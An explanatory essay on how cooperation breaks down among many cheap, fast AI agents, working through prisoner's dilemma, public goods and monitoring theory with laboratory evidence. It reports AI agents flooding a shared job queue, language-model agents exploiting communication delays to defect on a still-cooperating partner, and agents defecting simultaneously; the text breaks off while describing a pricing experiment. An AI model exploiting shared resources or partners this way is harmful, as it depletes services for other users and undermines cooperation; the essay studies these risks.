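# How cooperation unravels when agents act cheaply and at large scale

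## Cooperative norms and what cheap action at scale changes

More and more people hand errands to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that act on their own towards a goal someone gave them. Agents working for different people often use the same online service, which can handle only so many requests. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case in which many assistants, each with a different user, send requests to one service. Each can hold back a little, which keeps the service quick, or take all it can for its own user. If too many take all they can, the service slows down for everybody. The assistants have no information about who the others are and no way to agree on a rule. They also make these choices too quickly and too often for users to approve each one, so a user approves a general policy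 instead. A policy such as "finish my jobs as soon as possible" gives the agent little reason to hold back.

Cooperation can break down even among people who know each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated researchers whose agents shared one overnight budget that was too small for everyone's jobs. The separate agents completed less valuable work than a single agent serving the whole group.

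Cooperation is conduct that benefits the group at some sacrifice to oneself, such as holding back when one could take everything, which would be defection. When most participants (people, firms or AI agents) hold back and expect the others to do the same, the group has a norm. Many such norms have needed little defending because breaking them took effort, someone would probably have noticed who did it, and the people affected could retaliate in kind. An agent that can act with almost no effort or expense, thousands of times an hour and under any number of names, can weaken all three protections at once.

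### The basic games

Game theorists study the problem with a few small games, and the prisoner's dilemma is the smallest. Two participants each choose, at the same moment, to cooperate or defect. A participant's payoff depends on both choices:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −l |
| Defect | 1 + g | 0 |

Here g is the gain from defecting on a cooperator and l is the loss from cooperating with a defector, and both are above zero. A participant does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting 1 + g instead of 1 if the other cooperates and 0 instead of −l if the other defects. So two participants who each act in their own interest get 0 each, when they could have had 1 each by cooperating.

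Any prisoner's dilemma converts to this form. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) report an experiment with 266 students. Players earned 25 points each for mutual defection and, in one version, 32 each for mutual cooperation. When only one player defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. Subtracting 25 from every figure and dividing by 7 (the difference between 32 and 25) gives g ≈ 2.57 and l ≈ 1.86. In another version mutual cooperation earned 48 each, which lowers g to about 0.09, because g measures the temptation to defect relative to what the pair would lose by moving from mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

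With more than two participants the usual model is the public goods game. Each of n participants has one unit and either contributes it or keeps it. The game multiplies the contributions by a factor k, larger than 1 but smaller than n, and shares the result equally. If n_c participants contribute, then in the version that Willis and colleagues use

payoff = k · n_c / n, plus 1 for a participant who kept the unit.

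Take four participants and k = 2. Every contribution then returns half a unit to each of the four.

| Others who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

In every row, a participant gains 0.5 by keeping the unit but lowers the other three participants' combined payoff by 1.5. Each participant therefore gets 2 if all four contribute, but only 1 if all four keep their units. Subtracting 1 from every payoff gives the prisoner's dilemma again. Universal cooperation then gives each participant 1, universal defection gives each 0, a lone defector gets 1.5, and a lone contributor gets −0.5, so g and l are both 0.5.

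In both games, the payoffs available tomorrow are the same whatever happens today. A common-pool resource is different because it is a stock that overuse depletes. In Willis and colleagues' version, each restrained participant in a group of n takes 1/(2n) of the current stock, each greedy one takes twice that, and what remains regrows up to a ceiling. In a group of four, the stock returns to its ceiling every round if everyone shows restraint, but it is permanently destroyed in one round if everyone is greedy.

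The cases in between can be worked out from the same rules. With one permanently greedy participant among four, the stock shrinks each round until it settles at 44% of its ceiling. For the first twelve rounds, that participant takes more than it would have by showing restraint. From the thirteenth round on it takes less, because a greedy share of the smaller stock is worth less than a restrained share of the full one. Whether greed is worthwhile therefore depends on how much the participant values those later rounds. With two greedy participants, the stock keeps shrinking towards zero.

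### Repetition and the threat to stop cooperating

The discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a participant gives to the next round's payoff compared with this round's. It can also represent the chance that there will be a next round. Experimenters create this chance in the laboratory by having a computer decide at random after each round, with known odds, whether the game continues.

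Repetition matters because it makes a threat possible. Suppose both players of the prisoner's dilemma follow the strategy that game theorists call Grim: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. Keeping to it pays 1 in every round, which is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ) in total. Defecting pays 1 + g once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore worth keeping up when 1/(1 − δ) is at least 1 + g, which rearranges to

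δ ≥ g / (1 + g).

The discount factor must be at least one third when g = 0.5, as in the four-player example, and at least 0.72 when g = 2.57. Few real groups threaten anything as drastic as Grim, but it is the harshest threat available in this game, so if it fails to deter, milder threats will too.

The folk theorem generalises the point by showing that sufficiently patient participants who can observe one another can sustain cooperation in a repeated game. But the same participants can also sustain mutual defection, and the theorem doesn't predict which outcome they will reach. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers. It finds that people playing their seventh repeated game opened with cooperation 14% of the time when δ was below the threshold and 49% of the time when it was above. The threshold clearly matters,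 but about half the opening moves above it were still defections.

### Four things that cheap action changes

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Anyone with a telephone could have done this decades ago, but hardly anyone did, presumably because the extra choice wasn't worth an evening of calls. If defecting gains g but takes effort worth c, the defector nets only g − c, and where c is larger than g nobody needs deterring. An agent that makes the calls with almost no effort reduces c to almost zero, and the norm then has to rest on threats that may never have been necessary before.

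The number of acts and actors also grows. As Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?*, a provider can copy software at negligible cost, so the supply of agents has no obvious ceiling. They expect that when acts such as applying for a job or sending a message take so little effort, it will be individually rational for people to have their agents do them in bulk, even though part of an application's value used to be that someone had bothered to write it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a small-scale case in which agents sharing a job queue made 2.4 million requests in one run and got 117 jobs accepted.

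Shortening the time between acts has a less clear effect on cooperation. When rounds follow one another more closely, the next round should matter more, which raises δ and favours cooperation. But the people and institutions overseeing the agents do not speed up to match. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) note in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that an AI system can adopt a policy change in days that would take an organisation months, and that laws and customs change even more slowly. If punishment depends on a human noticing a defection, it may come thousands of acts too late.

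Finally, new identities become easier to create. Shahidi and colleagues observe that someone banned from a platform for sending spam through an agent can open more accounts. One operator (the person or organisation behind one or more agents) can also run many false identities at the same time, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Easy access to new identities weakens the argument from repetition more than the other changes do. Grim works because a defector gets 0 in every later round. A defector who can return in the next round as a stranger and find new cooperators gets 1 + g every time. No discount factor is then high enough to deter defection, because more patient defectors place more value on those future gains.

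### Two senses of unravelling

Cooperation unravels when a group moves from mostly cooperating to mostly defecting, which can happen in two ways. In the first, the incentives fail because the gain from defection rises or the threat weakens until δ falls below g/(1 + g), and cooperating is no longer worthwhile for each participant. In the second, the incentives are still sufficient, but participants lose confidence in one another and gradually start defecting, even though cooperation could have lasted.

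The 2011 experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette contains an example of each. Students played dozens of repeated games with changing partners. In the version with g ≈ 2.57 and an even chance of another round, δ was 0.5, below the threshold of 0.72, so cooperation could not last. The share who cooperated in the opening round of a game fell from 29% early in the sessions to 5.5% after more than a hundred interactions. This nearly complete collapse was a failure of incentives. In two other versions, δ was above the threshold but cooperating was risky. There the share fell more slowly, from an already low 31% to 22%, although the payoffs did not make a decline necessary.

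How risky cooperation is can be put as a number. Suppose a participant expects the other to play Grim with probability q and otherwise to defect throughout. Playing Grim is then the better choice only if

q ≥ l / (l + δ/(1 − δ) − g).

For the students with g ≈ 2.57 and a three-in-four chance of another round, q is 0.81, so they had to be about 81% sure that a stranger would cooperate for cooperating to be worthwhile. When mutual cooperation earned 48 points, with the same chance of another round, 16% was enough, and all three groups that played this version reached high levels of cooperation.

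The formula also connects the two senses. Let δ be 0.75 and l be 0.5. With g = 0.5, a participant needs to be only 17% confident that the other will cooperate. If g rises to 2.8, cooperation is still barely sustainable, but the required confidence rises to 71%. Making defection easier can therefore do harm well before g crosses the threshold, because a norm that could withstand plenty of doubt becomes one that a few bad experiences could end. Some norms will probably fail this way without anyone being able to say when keeping them stopped making sense. The distinction also matters in practice because a group that has only lost confidence may recover if its members can reassure one another, while reassurance won't help a group whose members each do better by defecting.

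### Warnings and hopes about AI agents

Hammond and colleagues, more than forty researchers writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, give the broadest warning. They argue that AI could help actors overcome the technical, legal and social barriers that usually restrain selfish behavior, and that delegating decisions to agents could increase the speed and scale of conflict. They define conflict as any outcome in which some party could have been better off without making the others worse off, which includes depleting a shared resource as well as war. Without ways to govern agents that use shared resources, they write, those resources may quickly run out or become available only to a powerful few.

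Trivedi and colleagues dispute a more specific belief, that competition will produce cooperative AI without anyone designing for it because users and regulators will drop systems that behave badly. They argue that selection favours cooperation only when agents deal repeatedly with identifiable partners, there is some means of reputation and punishment, and selection has enough time to work before the damage accumulates. AI deployment, they say, systematically violates these conditions, since dealings are often anonymous or pass through intermediaries and a firm can retrain a system or deploy it through a shell company. This is too strong as a general claim, because agents that maintain one company's code deal with the same identifiable partners every day. But it fits the shared service very well, and it would fit most places where anyone may send an agent.

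Others hope that the same fall in costs will help people cooperate. Finding the right people, negotiating with them and holding them to the result has always been expensive, and Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, argues that AI is collapsing those costs. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier hopes for decentralised bargaining among agents on a scale that people could never manage themselves. Krier also co-wrote the Hammond report, which is consistent with this hope because it accepts that AI could monitor agreements and mediate disputes. Shahidi and colleagues expect the same agents to make contracts cheaper but also to congest markets, and they leave the net effect as an empirical question.

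Much then depends on which activities become easier first in a given setting. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) surveys the theory of cooperation in big populations and stresses who meets whom, what they know about each other, and which rewards and punishments are feasible. Agents could improve all of these. If the assistants at the shared service could identify one another and make binding promises, dividing its capacity would be fairly easy. In that example, however, they can do neither, and they can send another request with almost no effort or expense.

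## Why cooperation is harder to sustain in large groups

The argument for Grim depends on every defection being detected. This holds in a pair, because each player sees what the other did. A larger group may miss a defection, or notice one but not know who defected. The detection probability, p, is the chance that the group notices a defection and traces it to the right participant. Threats deter defection less as p falls, and much of the difficulty of sustaining cooperation in large groups comes from p falling as groups grow.

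### How likely detection has to be

Consider a participant in a group where everyone is cooperating. Cooperation pays 1 a round. Defecting pays an extra g in the round when it happens, but if the others find out, they never cooperate with the defector again, which leaves it with 0 from then on. Losing all future cooperation costs δ + δ² + … = δ/(1 − δ), and a defector loses it with probability p. Defection therefore doesn't pay as long as g is no larger than pδ/(1 − δ), which rearranges to

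p ≥ g(1 − δ)/δ.

When detection is certain (p = 1), this becomes the earlier threshold, δ ≥ g/(1 + g). The condition is the same for an agent that plans to defect in every round until caught, because it faces the same choice each round.

For g = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, p must be at least 0.026, so catching one defection in 38 is enough. The table gives the minimum p for that gain and for the larger gain in Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment.

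| | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5 | 17% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| g = 2.57 | 86% | 14% | 2.6% |

Patient participants can apparently live with very poor detection. But the condition leaves out mistakes. Suppose the group also punishes an innocent cooperator with probability f each round. Cooperation is then worth only 1/(1 − δ + δf), because it may end at any time through no fault of the cooperator, and the deterrent is the difference p − f. The condition becomes

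δ(p − f)/(1 − δ + δf) ≥ g.

With g = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, a false-alarm rate f of 1% raises the required detection probability p from 2.6% to 4.1%. If f equals p, even severe punishment deters no one, because a participant is equally likely to be punished whether it cooperates or defects. Cooperation in a large group therefore depends on how much a single defection changes what the others see.

### The folk theorem and the patience it assumes

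As Wolitzky states it, the folk theorem applies to a group whose members all observe one another's acts. It covers any combination of average payoffs that the group could reach by some pattern of play and that gives each member more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Subject to a technical condition on the payoffs, the group can sustain any such combination as an equilibrium if the discount factor is close enough to 1. In an equilibrium, no member gains by changing strategy alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the others can force a player down to 0, so mutual cooperation, which gives each player 1, qualifies.

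When all the members play Grim, the discount factor they need to sustain cooperation depends on the gain from defecting and the value of what they would lose, not on the number of members. Wolitzky points out that if everybody sees everything and expects the same response, there is no obvious reason for cooperation to be harder in a group of a thousand than in a pair. Both assumptions become less believable as the group grows.

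The theorem also holds with some noise. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin extended it in 1994 to groups whose members share a single imperfect public signal, as long as the signal's statistical pattern differs depending on who defected. The signal can be almost uninformative, because if δ is close enough to 1, so much future value is at stake that even a tiny change in the odds of losing it will deter defection. But the result fixes the size of the group and lets patience rise as far as necessary. It doesn't show how patient 10,000 participants have to be, or whether real participants are ever that patient.

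### When the group sees only a total

Suppose each assistant in the shared online service intends to hold back but accidentally takes too much in 5% of rounds, perhaps because its user's job turned out larger than expected. After each round, the assistants learn how many of them took too much, but not which ones. Their only possible punishment is to stop cooperating permanently once that number reaches some limit.

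Accidents alone will soon trip a low limit, but one more greedy assistant will almost never trip a high one, because the number of others who were greedy must be exactly one short of the limit. We can find the largest gain from defection that such an alarm can deter by applying the condition with false alarms to every possible limit, with δ = 0.95.

| Members | Largest gain (g) that any limit can deter |
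|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 |

For groups of a hundred or more, each tenfold increase in size divides the figure by a little more than three, because the random variation in the total grows with the square root of the group's size. Even where the alarm works, false alarms reduce the value of cooperation. A hundred members can barely deter g = 0.5 by stopping when nine are greedy, but accidents will trigger a stop after about 16 rounds on average, which lowers the value of cooperation from 20 to about 9.

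The pattern in the table is general. In *Repeated Games with Many Players* (forthcoming in *Theoretical Economics*), Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) study punishments that make everyone's prospects rise and fall together, as a price war does among firms. They prove that these can motivate a large group only if 1/(1 − δ), roughly the number of future rounds that matter to a participant, grows almost exponentially with the number of members. To avoid constant false alarms, the group has to punish only when the total is very unusual, and a single act almost never determines whether it is. They take their motto from David Hume, who thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow because each would see that shirking meant "the abandoning of the whole project", but that a thousand people could not. The theorem supports Hume, at least for groups that have no other way to punish.

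### A limit on what anyone will give up

*An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2018) shows that the signal itself limits how much cooperation punishment can sustain, even if the punishment treats members differently or depends on the whole history of totals.

In computer science, a published statistic is differentially private if it reveals very little about any one person in the data. The same definition can be applied to the public signal in a repeated game. When one participant changes its action, the probability of any event in the signal (for instance, that the reported load exceeds some figure) changes by at most a factor of e^ε, plus or minus γ. When ε and γ are small, whatever the group observes would have been nearly as likely if that participant had behaved differently, so the signal gives the group little evidence of whether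 that participant defected.

Scale the payoffs so that the best possible round pays 1 and the worst pays 0. Then in any equilibrium in which strategies depend on the public signals, after any history, the most that a participant can be giving up in a round by cooperating is

δ(ε + γ)/(1 − δ).

The proof compares what a participant gains now by defecting for one round with what it loses later. The others can punish the defection only by changing their later behaviour, which depends on the signal, and the defection barely changes the signal's odds. Since the average value of the future lies between 0 and 1, a change that small can lower it by at most ε + γ. The present has weight 1 − δ and the future has weight δ, so the participant will cooperate only if (1 − δ) × gain ≤ δ(ε + γ). Dividing by 1 − δ gives the bound, which has the same form as the detection condition, with ε + γ in place of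 p.

If δ = 0.99 and ε + γ = 0.001, the bound is 99 × 0.001, or about 0.1. In the four-player public goods game with g = 0.5, payoffs ranged from −0.5 to 1.5, so the temptation was a quarter of the range, or 0.25 on this scale. A signal this faint cannot support cooperation when the temptation is that large a share of the range, even among participants who value the next round at 99% of the current one.

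Signals easily become this faint. If the group inspects k of its n members at random and publishes only what it finds, then ε + γ is k/n, so inspecting 10 members out of 10,000 gives the 0.001 in the example. If instead everyone sees the share of members who chose each act, blurred by noise of a fixed size, Pai and colleagues calculate that ε + γ shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n. This result depends on the noise, because with a perfectly accurate total and no accidents, one defection among a million would still be detectable. But the total load on a shared service also varies with honest demand, and nobody can subtract that out exactly.

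The same bound applies to cooperation that harms outsiders. In one of the paper's examples, firms in a market observe only a price that fluctuates with demand. As the number of firms grows, each has less reason to restrict its output for the sake of the others, and collusion collapses. More generally, if a large group cannot use threats to make its members contribute, it cannot use them to make members act harmfully either.

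### Information per member

Pai and colleagues hold patience fixed and ask what happens as the group grows. Sugaya and Wolitzky let size, patience and information all vary at once, and find that what counts is the ratio

(1 − δ)N/C.

Cooperation is hard to sustain when the ratio (1 − δ)N/C is very large. N is the number of members, and 1 − δ is the discount rate, which measures their impatience. C is the channel capacity of the monitoring, which is the most information, in bits, that the group's signal can carry in one round about what each member did. When the ratio is very large, members on average do almost exactly what suits them best in the current round. If patience is held constant, the number of bits per round needed to support cooperation grows in proportion to the number of members.

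The shared service could report either a single load figure or a yes-or-no record of each account's conduct. A load figure with a thousand possible values carries at most about 10 bits, whether it covers 10 assistants or 10,000. With δ = 0.99 and 10,000 assistants, the ratio is then at least 10. Individual records can carry up to one bit per assistant, which brings the ratio as low as 0.01. It could stay that low with a million users, because the number of records grows with the number of users. Sugaya and Wolitzky's earlier draft of the same paper gives eBay and Airbnb ratings as real examples of individual records. For common-pool resources, people usually have only aggregate figures, such as a market price or the level of a fish stock.

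A group does not need complete records to sustain cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove that random auditing, in which the group learns each member's conduct with a fixed probability, comes close to the best possible use of limited information. Because an audit identifies a particular member, the group can end that member's benefits without reducing anyone else's. A member who faces even a small chance of an audit therefore has a great deal to lose, but loses nothing when someone else fails one.

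For the assistants with a 5% accident rate and δ = 0.95, auditing 2.8% of them each round and permanently cutting off any that were greedy is enough to deter g = 0.5, provided the others carry on as before. The same audit rate works for a hundred assistants or a million. An honest assistant will occasionally lose its access over an accident, but rarely enough that cooperation is still worth about 19.5 out of a possible 20. Under the alarm based on totals, cooperation was worth about 9 with a hundred members, and with a thousand the alarm could not deter this gain at all.

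The number of audits needed, however, grows with the group. An audit rate of 2.8% means about 280 audits a round among 10,000 members and about 28,000 among a million, so a group with a fixed number of inspectors sees its audit rate fall as it expands. This is why auditing 10 members a round would be ample in a group of 100 but fails in a group of 10,000.

Large groups that do cooperate seem to rely mainly on monitoring individuals and punishing those who break the rules. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a government-sanctioned cartel of more than 7,000 producers that accounts for over 90% of Canadian output. The federation monitors its members' sales. Producers who break its rules may have their sugar shacks searched and their syrup impounded, and they may be fined and eventually lose their farms. It seems unlikely that any one producer keeps to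 the quota for fear of starting a general price war. They suggest the same is true of the farmers, fishers and herders in Elinor Ostrom's studies of shared resources, who also relied on watching individuals and penalizing offenders.

The theory is much better at ranking ways of monitoring than at predicting when a given group will stop cooperating, so the ratio doesn't give a threshold for any particular group. Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorems on auditing and on collective punishment are limit results, which don't establish the size or level of patience at which they begin to apply. Their theorem on when cooperation fails does give an explicit bound for a group of any size, as Pai and colleagues' does, but the bound is very loose at ordinary sizes. With a discount factor of δ = 0.99, 5% accidents, a yes-or-no signal and a temptation equal to a quarter of the payoff range, it rules out full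 cooperation only above roughly 700,000 members. The simple alarm already fails with 1,000 members at that discount factor. There is also a gap, though only a factor of log N, between the conditions under which they can prove that cooperation fails and those under which they can prove that it is possible.

### Participants who always defect

So far we have assumed that everyone is willing to cooperate when it benefits them. A large group will nearly always contain someone who isn't. If each member independently has a 1% chance of being such a person, a group of 500 has more than a 99% chance of containing at least one.

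*Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) uses the term "bad apple" for a participant who takes the same uncooperative action in every round, whatever the others do. If members are anonymous, so that nobody can treat one differently from another, a few bad apples can destroy cooperation among all the rest. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved this in 2020 for any fixed probability that a member is a bad apple, however small, provided the group is large enough. More patience doesn't help, and neither does observing exactly how many members defected.

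Cooperation is harder to sustain in large groups because an ordinary member can imitate a bad apple, someone who always defects, with little effect on how the others respond. Suppose each of 1,000 members has a 1% chance of being a bad apple, so the group expects about ten, give or take three. If an ordinary member also always defects, the others might face eleven defectors instead of ten, but eleven was already nearly as likely. The imitator therefore changes the probability of any given response by at most about 13 percentage points, and by little more than 1 in a group of 100,000. As a result, the imitator does about as well as a real bad apple. Defectors do better than cooperators who face the same group, so imitation is worthwhile unless ordinary members were hardly cooperating already.

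This argument requires the number of bad apples to be uncertain. If everyone knew there were exactly ten, an eleventh defector would show that someone other than a bad apple had defected. A large open group is unlikely to know the exact number.

Recognisable identities make cooperation easier to sustain, but Sugaya and Wolitzky show that it still fails if a defector always ends up with more than the average member, by a margin that grows with the number of members who act differently from the defector. They compare two versions of a public goods game. In the first, members can send money to those who contribute, at a small cost per transfer. A free-rider who pays nobody keeps its own contribution, benefits from everyone else's and ends up with more than the average member, so voluntary contributions collapse in a large population even though the rewards go to contributors. In the second,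 the group can fine non-contributors without their consent. A fine can leave a free-rider with less than the average member, which gives ordinary members a reason to behave differently from bad apples.

Exclusion can punish defectors as a fine would. In a prisoner's dilemma between partners who recognise each other, members can keep cooperating among themselves while they all defect against a known defector. But if each act of cooperation also benefits the whole population by a large enough amount, the defector still receives that benefit, and exclusion no longer hurts enough. A shared service is better protected if it can suspend or slow down individual accounts. If it can only slow down for everybody, defectors are a serious threat to it.

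Recognising a defector is also of little use to people who will rarely meet it again. Wolitzky surveys a theorem about groups whose members meet in random pairs, know whom they are facing, and observe only their own encounters. If each pair meets often, it can sustain cooperation by itself, and a few members who always defect spoil only their own relationships. If (1 − δ)N is large, where δ is the discount factor and N is the group's size, any two members meet rarely compared with how far ahead they look. Even a small proportion of members who always defect then brings the whole group close to universal defection.

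Gossip restores cooperation in this model. When partners can tell each other what they think of everyone else before they play, each meeting passes on information about the entire membership, and cooperation requires (1 − δ) log N to be small, rather than (1 − δ)N. For δ = 0.99 and 1,000 members, (1 − δ)N is 10, while (1 − δ) log N is about 0.07. Gossip therefore makes the condition much easier to meet, although it relies on each member keeping the same name.

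### Groups of different sizes in the laboratory

Experiments on group size have given conflicting results, largely because changing the number of players usually changes something else too. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. They avoided one such complication by basing each player's payoff on the proportion of the others who cooperated. This kept the gain from being the only defector and the loss from being the only cooperator the same at every group size, along with the minimum discount factor needed for cooperation to be an equilibrium. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment in games that lasted a minute on average, and their discount factor was well above that minimum.

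Cooperation fell from 57.2% in pairs to 13.2% in groups of nine. The difference grew as players gained experience. Between the first seven games and the last seven, cooperation rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 in groups of three. Players in groups of four or more didn't learn to cooperate, and those groups rarely or never reached full cooperation.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to doubt about what the others will do. This is unravelling in the second sense, where the incentives are sufficient but players lack confidence in each other. If everyone either plays Grim or always defects, one defector ends cooperation for the whole group, so a player has to believe that all the others will cooperate. When g and l are equal, the player must think the probability of this is at least g(1 − δ)/δ, the same fraction as in the detection condition. With g = l = 0.5 and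 δ = 0.95, a player in a pair needs to be only 2.6% confident in the other. In a group of ten, the player needs to be 67% confident in each of the others, and in a group of a hundred, 96%. Real players are more forgiving than Grim, so these figures probably overstate the problem, but cooperation also fell with group size in the experiment.

In separate sessions, players could use a slider to choose any degree of cooperation, rather than all or nothing. This led to much less cooperation, even though partial cooperation might seem a safe way to build trust. The result is discouraging for shared resources, where participants nearly always choose how much to take.

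Public goods experiments have often found more cooperation in larger groups. In a study by Diederich and colleagues, cited by Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 1,110 people played in groups of 10, 40 and 100, and the larger groups contributed more. Nosenzo and colleagues compared groups of four and eight and found that the larger ones contributed more when each contribution returned little to each member, and less when it returned a lot.

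Experimenters in this tradition often hold constant what each member gets back from a contribution, so each contribution does more total good as the group grows. If every unit contributed returns half a unit to each member, the multiplier k is 2 in a group of four and 50 in a group of a hundred. In prisoner's dilemma terms, g, the gain from defecting relative to the gain from full cooperation, falls from 0.5 to about 0.01. If k had stayed at 2, g would have risen to 0.98. Generosity in these large groups is therefore weak evidence of how people would treat a resource of fixed capacity, where adding a member doesn't make anyone's restraint more productive. Most of the games also had a known last round, so they provide little evidence about threats that depend on the future.

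*Group Size and Cooperation among Strangers* (Duffy and Xie, 2016) reports the clearest case of larger groups cooperating more in an indefinitely repeated game. Each human player was placed in a community with eleven computer programs. In every round, the software randomly divided the community into pairs in one version of the experiment and into groups of six in the other. The programs cooperated until they met a defection and then defected for the rest of the game, so retaliation spread from partner to partner, and the players knew this. People cooperated 80% of the time in groups of six and 36% in pairs. In the second half of the session, the figures were 87% and 36%.

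The community had twelve members in both versions, so a larger group meant more witnesses to each defection. Someone who defected in a pair alerted one program and could expect to meet several not yet alerted before the news spread. Defecting in a group of six alerted five at once. Duffy and Xie chose the payoffs so that the threat was enough to deter defection in groups of six but not in pairs, and the players did cooperate more in groups of six. Only 22 people played, in one session for each version, but the difference is large and theory predicts it.

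Duffy and Xie also used the programs to remove any doubt about what the others would do, because they expected such doubt to grow with the size of the group. Their experiment therefore isolates the advantage of having more witnesses. Martínez-Martínez and Normann held the incentives constant, so their experiment isolates the disadvantage of having more people to trust. Real groups usually have some of both. The assistants at the shared service have the disadvantage without the advantage, because every newcomer is one more stranger to rely on and none of them is a witness as long as they see only the total load.

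## When faster interaction helps cooperation and when it does not

AI agents can respond to one another much faster than people can, and a fast response leaves a defector little time to profit. Suppose each participant earns 1 point a minute by cooperating, and a defector earns an extra 2 points a minute until the other participant defects in response. The defector gains an extra 20 points if the response takes ten minutes, but only about 0.03 if it takes one second. For that small gain, the defector may lose all the points that further cooperation would have earned.

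### Two players who can respond at once

In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) tested this with students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who played 60-second prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. In the main version, players could switch between cooperating and defecting whenever they liked, saw each other's switches almost immediately, and earned money continuously. In a second version, the minute had eight stages, and players learned the other's choice only at the end of each stage. In a third, one choice counted for the whole minute. Players changed partners after every minute. The table gives the median share of the minute that pairs spent in mutual cooperation after players had completed 12 games, with the payoffs converted to g and l (the loss from cooperating with a defector).

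| g | l | Switching at any time | Eight stages | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 93.1% | 75% | 0% |
| 1.33 | 0.67 | 89.0% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 4 | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |

When players could switch moves freely, the median player responded to a defection in 0.62 seconds, so a defector usually profited for only about 1% of the game. Offering to cooperate also carried little risk, because a player whose partner didn't follow could switch back within a second or so. The computer chose the opening moves at random, and 95% of the pairs that didn't start in mutual cooperation reached it at some point, typically in less than three seconds.

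Most pairs cooperated until the last few seconds, even though these games had a known end. In theory, neither player has a reason to cooperate in the last instant, so each should defect just before it, then just before that, and so on back to the start. Friedman and Oprea explain the result by comparing the loss from waiting too long to defect with the loss from defecting too early. With g = 1.33, full cooperation earned 10 points. A player who planned to cooperate until the end, and to respond to any defection, could lose at most 0.12 points compared with the best possible timing. A player who quit half a minute before the partner would have lost about 2.9. With eight stages, waiting too long could lose a player 1.5 points, which made quitting early much more attractive.

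Further sessions varied the number of stages from 2 to 60. Cooperation never developed with two or four stages, and with 60 it came close to the level reached with free switching. There is therefore strong evidence that fast responses help pairs who see each other's choices perfectly. This evidence doesn't carry over easily to larger groups, where Martínez-Martínez and Normann found little cooperation even though players could switch at any moment.

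### AI agents with delayed replies

Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, ran a similar one-minute game with two AI agents. They used GPT-5-mini in some trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in others. Each agent chose every second whether to cooperate or defect, and its choice took effect and became visible to the other agent only after a fixed delay. They tested delays from 0 to 20 seconds, with ten trials for each. The prompt told the agents about the delay and asked them to maximise their own reward, but didn't suggest exploiting the delay. The payoffs correspond to g = 1.

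Both models cooperated most with no delay and least with a delay of 5 or 10 seconds. Cooperation partly recovered at 15 or 20 seconds, giving a U-shaped curve. Exploitation, where one agent defected while the other was still cooperating, rose and then fell, while mutual defection changed little. In a trial with a 5-second delay, one agent reasoned that its partner "didn't retaliate against my defection", took this for patience, and defected, though the retaliation may not have arrived yet.

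Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the recovery to the way these agents retaliated. They gave both agents the same personality, which included high agreeableness, and the agents mostly copied each other's last move but soon went back to cooperating. A moderate delay made them more likely to defect and left time for a long exchange of defections and reprisals. A very long delay made them even more likely to defect, but left time for fewer reprisals. A simple simulation reproduced the curve with agents that copied their partner's last move 80% or 90% of the time and otherwise defected with a probability proportional to the delay.

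The drop at moderate delays agrees with the human results, but the recovery is probably a poor guide to longer relationships, because a 20-second delay takes up a third of the game. The agents also saw only the last 15 seconds of play, so by the time a reprisal took effect, they could no longer see the defection that provoked it. Both agents always had the same delay, so the study shows that agents exploit slow replies, but not what happens when a fast agent meets a slow one.

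Fast replies also help little when agents defect at the same time. When Anthropic had its agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected simultaneously, which greatly reduced their earnings. People vary more in when they stop cooperating.

### Sellers who match each other's prices

In the early 1990s, US airlines began using a computer system that let them change fares quickly and watch their rivals' fares. Friedman and Oprea recount that, according to the Department of Justice, the airlines used it to keep prices high, costing consumers up to $2 billion. This was cooperation too, since each airline gave up the business it could have won by undercutting the others.

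Anthropic's pricing experiment in August 2026 put AI agents in the same position. Three to eight agents acted as sellers with identical wholesale costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. In the standard version of this game, buyers go to the cheapest seller. A seller that slightly undercuts an agreed price takes the whole market instead of an equal share, so g is about 2 with three sellers and about 7 with eight. If every seller undercuts, the price falls to cost.

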